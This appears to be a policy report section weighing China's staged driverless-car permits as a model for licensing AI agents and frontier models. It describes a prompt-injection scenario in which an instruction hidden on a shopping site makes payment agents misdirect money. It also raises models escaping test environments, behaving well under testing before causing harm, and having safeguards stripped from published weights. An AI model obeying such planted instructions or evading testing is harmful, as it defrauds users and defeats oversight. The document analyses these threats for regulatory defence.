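Logging an AI assistant's use also intrudes more on privacy than logging a car's trips. A car's records show where it went and what its cameras saw, but an assistant's may cover the user's health, finances and family. A regulator could ask companies to keep full logs for a limited time and send officials only records of incidents and random samples. This would give officials less information than Shanghai's vehicle platform does.

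### Safety files and suspension

An AI developer could write a safety file like the one the mandatory standard requires for Level 3 and Level 4 cars. The file would list the ways the model could cause serious harm, describe the safeguards against each, and give the test results.

Driverless cars can be measured against an attentive human driver, and an AI agent that handles payments might be measured against a careful clerk. A general-purpose model has no such benchmark, because nobody does all the jobs it can do. Testers can also prove that a model is able to attack a network by having it attack one, but a failed attempt doesn't prove that it is unable to, because a better prompt or an extra tool might let it succeed.

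Some methods used for cars may eventually carry over to frontier AI. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, China's vehicle standards committee published six draft guidance documents on AI in cars on 10 November 2026, including one on assessing its risks and another on testing systems in which a single AI model does the driving.

Suspension works better for some AI services than for cars. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it everywhere within minutes, with no vehicles to collect. But if hospitals or banks depend on the model, officials may hesitate to suspend it. They would need to require a backup before the service became that important.

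Suspending a public AI service does not necessarily stop the company from using the model internally. Staff might still have it write code or run experiments, and current rules require no filing for that. Tests on a closed track are also out of public view, but the track physically confines the car, while an AI model can reach outside systems over a network. AI models have already broken into other organisations' systems during testing.

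### An invented permit ladder for a payment agent

China's May 2026 guidance defines AI agents as systems with abilities that include autonomous perception and memory (Tang, 2026, *China to Promote Innovative Development of AI Agents*). Huanqiu warned in a commentary on the guidance that agents need extensive access to computers and other resources, so their mistakes can do more harm than a wrong answer. It gave faulty automated trades and data leaks as examples.

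The ladder below is an invention for explanation. No authority has proposed it, and all its numbers are illustrative.

| Step | Evidence needed to enter | What the logs add | What stops the trial | Software updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Offline tests with a simulated bank | Safety file and a list of permitted actions | Every instruction, action and result, with the software version | An attempt to leave the test environment or disable the logs | Allowed, but all tests start again |
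| 2. 100 supervised users | 100,000 simulated payments, none unauthorised; attacks by outside testers fail | Every correction by the person who approves payments | One unauthorised payment | Company tells officials and first replays recorded tasks |
| 3. 10,000 users, each with a cap of 1,000 yuan a day | 15,000 supervised payments, with fewer than one correction per 1,000 | Complaints, refunds and a random sample for outside review | The same error in five accounts within an hour | 100 users try the new version for a week |
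| 4. General release, with the same cap for each user | Three million payments with an audited loss rate; a drill in which banks cut off the agent | Incident reports to officials | Payments to new recipients exceed a national limit | Gradual release; a new ability returns the agent to step 2 |

Each step replaces one protection with another. At step 2, a person catches errors before money moves. At step 3, most payments go through unchecked, but the cap limits the damage. At step 4, the company relies on the record from earlier steps and on the banks to stop payments quickly.

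The second step would detect common mistakes, such as paying the same electricity bill twice. The third would find rarer ones and show whether users complain when something goes wrong. An agent that passed could still make mistakes. At 50 million payments a day, an error rate of one in a million would mean 50 wrong payments a day, which a company could probably afford to refund.

### When every copy makes the same mistake

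The 50 errors a day are manageable because they are unrelated. A shared fault can affect a large part of a service at once, as in Wuhan, where one system failure stopped about 100 cars. If a criminal hid an instruction on a popular shopping site telling payment agents to transfer money to a certain account, every agent that read the page and followed the instruction would make the same mistake.

The individual cap does little to limit the total amount that could be misdirected. At 1,000 yuan per user per day, the daily maximum rises from 10 million yuan with 10,000 users to 10 billion with ten million. The fourth step therefore adds a national limit on payments to new recipients. Banks would have to enforce it, because the agent's own controls might fail along with the agent.

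The trial might also end before such an attack occurred. If successful attacks happened once a year on average, there would be an 85% chance of seeing none in 60 days, however many payments the agent made. Outside testers can partly make up for this by staging attacks, but only the kinds they have thought of.

Freezing new permits, as happened after the Wuhan outage, would not stop AI agents already in use. Suppose three companies build payment agents on the same model, and the hidden instruction defeats the first company's agent. Under a permit freeze alone, the other two agents would keep paying bills with the same weakness. Officials would need a register of the model and version behind each agent, and the power to make all three companies switch off payments. The agents could still read bills and remind users to pay by hand.

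### A model with dangerous cyber capability

By May 2026, concern about AI and hacking had led to renewed calls in Washington for government review of frontier models before release, centred on systems such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos (Castro, 2026). In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, Castro accepted that the cybersecurity concerns were legitimate but argued that prior approval was the wrong response.

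The payment ladder would be a poor fit for a model that can break into networks. A small trial of the payment agent limits the possible loss, since 100 users with a daily cap of 1,000 yuan each can lose at most 100,000 yuan a day. But a single user of the network-breaking model might disable a hospital that isn't part of the trial.

Limiting the number of users would still reduce the chance of admitting someone malicious. If one applicant in 10,000 planned an attack, and the company chose users at random, the chance of admitting at least one attacker would be about 1% with 100 users and 63% with 10,000. But a clean record with 100 users would be weak evidence that the next 9,900 would be safe to admit.

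A better scheme would choose users by who they are. Security teams at banks and software companies could use the model first, but only on systems they have permission to test, and the developer would log every target. Other defenders could then get access as they showed they could keep the model secure. This may be the best reply to Castro's concern about slowing innovation, because defenders would get the model while it was still closed to everyone else.

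Officials would also have to require the first permit much earlier. Offline tests could cause harm if the model escaped, so an inspector would need to check that the test environment was isolated before anyone tested the model. The company would then need permission for internal use before staff connected the model to its network. China's vehicle permits offer little guidance here, because a car tested only indoors cannot injure anyone on the street.

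### A model with open weights

If a developer plans to publish a model's weights, only the offline tests would work normally. The limit of 100 users would fail as soon as one of them passed on a copy. After publication, nobody would have to keep logs, observe a spending cap or install an update. If officials ordered a withdrawal, the developer could delete its own copy and stop offering downloads, but existing copies would still work.

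The four steps would in effect shrink to one decision, whether to publish the weights. A developer could first gather some evidence by offering the model on its own servers for several months. If 10,000 users found no serious problem, that would be informative about ordinary errors but less so about misuse, because people who download the weights can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Testers would therefore have to try removing the safeguards themselves and judge the model by what it could then do.

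Officials could still require permits for companies that build services on the published model. If a bank in Shanghai used it for a payment agent, officials could take the bank through all four steps, but they could not do this with a fraudster running the model on a private computer.

China also has an industrial reason to avoid such controls. Alibaba's Qwen models alone have been downloaded hundreds of millions of times, and a permit requirement could slow their spread. That makes a general licence for open weights less likely, even if officials believe publication carries risks.

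### Could cities compete over AI safety?

A city cannot attract a chatbot company by offering an easier filing, because the national CAC makes the final decision. A provincial CAC office might help local companies by working faster or asking fewer questions, but it could not guarantee approval. The race to the bottom described for driverless cars is therefore unlikely for the public release of chatbots.

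Cities also have few AI rules of their own to relax. In January 2025 Wang and colleagues found that local AI regulations mostly repeated existing provisions and promoted local industry. Competition over safety could become more serious if the national AI law let cities run their own sandboxes, as drafts from Nanjing and Hangzhou might allow, or license AI in hospitals and other local services. Cities could also compete for laboratories whose internal work falls outside CAC's rules, for example by offering cheap computing without asking how staff test their models.

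If cities could license public AI services, their incentives would be worse than with cars. A robotaxi mostly endangers people in the city that approved it. Suppose a model earns its home city 50 million yuan a year in tax and does 1 billion yuan of harm, spread evenly across the country. A city with 1% of the population bears 10 million yuan of the harm and has a net gain of 40 million, while the country loses 950 million. Central control over release removes much of this incentive.

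It also avoids asking every city to find specialists who can test frontier models. Even for driverless cars, Zhao, Cui and Liu (2026) found that regulators lacked capacity and tools and that enforcement varied between regions. The study's industry supporters, including the operators of the Beijing and Guangzhou demonstration zones, may want more uniform rules, but they are also well placed to know where supervision is weak.

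### Other precedents

The table compares driverless car licensing with four other possible models for licensing AI, on the two points where the vehicle system fails most clearly.

| Precedent | What officials control | Use inside the developer | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| City vehicle permits | An activity in a place | Little control | No control after release |
| Drug approval | A product, before sale | Some, if permission is needed for trials | A decision before release only |
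| China's AI filing | A service to the public | None | Covers public services built on them |
| Oversight of large developers | A company | Possible from the start | A decision before release only |
| A clinician's licence | A system doing a particular job | None | Covers licensed workplaces |

Drug approval resembles the pilot zones in that a company tests its product on a few people before it treats many. It has the advantage of being national, and regulators are used to harm that shows up only in statistics. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell found that a simple version would fit frontier AI badly because the product is hard to define, the possible harms are too uncertain to assign probabilities to, and the risks may spread from one system or user to others.

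The payment agent, for example, is hard to define as a product because its developer may change the model every month and each bank may connect different tools to it. A regulator would have to decide which changes created a new product. Shanghai faces the same question with robotaxis, and requires approval for every software update during demonstration operation. Approving every update to thousands of AI services would take far more staff.

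China's existing filing system is the easiest to extend. It is national, it applies before public launch, and companies already know the procedure. CAC could add tests for dangerous capabilities, each with its own pass mark, and stricter checks for agents that can spend money. The rules would still not cover internal use unless a new law changed their scope.

That gap is the best reason to regulate the developer. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that the law should cover large AI developers, whatever models they build and however people use them. Officials could then inspect a company's security and testing while a model was still in training. Similarly, under China's national rules for cars, MIIT already examines the manufacturer's safety management as well as the vehicle. This review of the manufacturer may be more useful for frontier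 AI than the city permits.

A professional licence suits narrower work. Eric Bressman, a health policy researcher, has argued that regulators should license and supervise generative AI in health care much as they do doctors, according to Penn LDI, a research institute at the University of Pennsylvania. Other researchers consider this especially important for systems that set their own goals and act without supervision. But a model that misreads a certain kind of scan could repeat the mistake in a thousand hospitals on the same day, rather than in one clinic as a doctor would.

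Financial sandboxes are the most developed Chinese alternative. Xu reports that by June 2021, about 18 months after the first trial began in Beijing, ten places had admitted 93 projects. An AI agent that makes payments would fit easily into one, because officials already know how to measure losses and limit transactions. A general-purpose model would be harder to fit, because most of its uses are outside finance.

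### The case for and against the comparison

The case for staged permits is that officials cannot write good detailed rules for a technology whose failures they have not yet seen, and waiting until they understand it may leave millions of people exposed to its risks. In May 2026, Fudan University's *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* called for lawmakers to proceed by "moving fast in small steps". China Daily (2026) reported that experts described the first Level 3 approvals similarly, as "safety-first incrementalism".

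A staged permit also requires the company to justify its own expansion. The company stays at 10,000 users until it produces evidence for the next step, whereas an ordinary approval lets it keep expanding until officials find a reason to stop it. Even if the earlier permits covered only minor tasks, such as ordering milk tea or paying electricity bills, officials would have used them to train inspectors, agree a format for logs and practise shutting down a service before a more dangerous model arrived.

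The argument against licensing frontier AI this way is that small trials protect people only if early failures are small, visible and reversible. A payment agent's failures usually meet those conditions, but a frontier model's first serious failure might be a break-in that nobody notices, or might follow the release of weights that nobody can withdraw. Limiting the number of users does not solve either problem.

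Xu favours trials but warns that they can mislead. Companies may hide risks in order to launch sooner. Results from trials that involve only leading companies and a single use may not apply elsewhere, and an update to the model can make them obsolete. A permit might then do harm by persuading banks and hospitals to trust a model more than the evidence justifies. Supporters can answer that these problems are reasons for better tests and shorter permits, and that releasing the model without a trial would provide even less evidence.

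The disagreement depends largely on whether models show warning signs before they cause serious harm. If they first make many minor attempts, such as trying to use a forbidden tool, a small trial with complete logs could reveal the danger in time. But if a model can behave well through months of testing and then cause a disaster on its first attempt, the trial would miss the danger, and officials would have to rely on controls imposed on the developer before any user has access.
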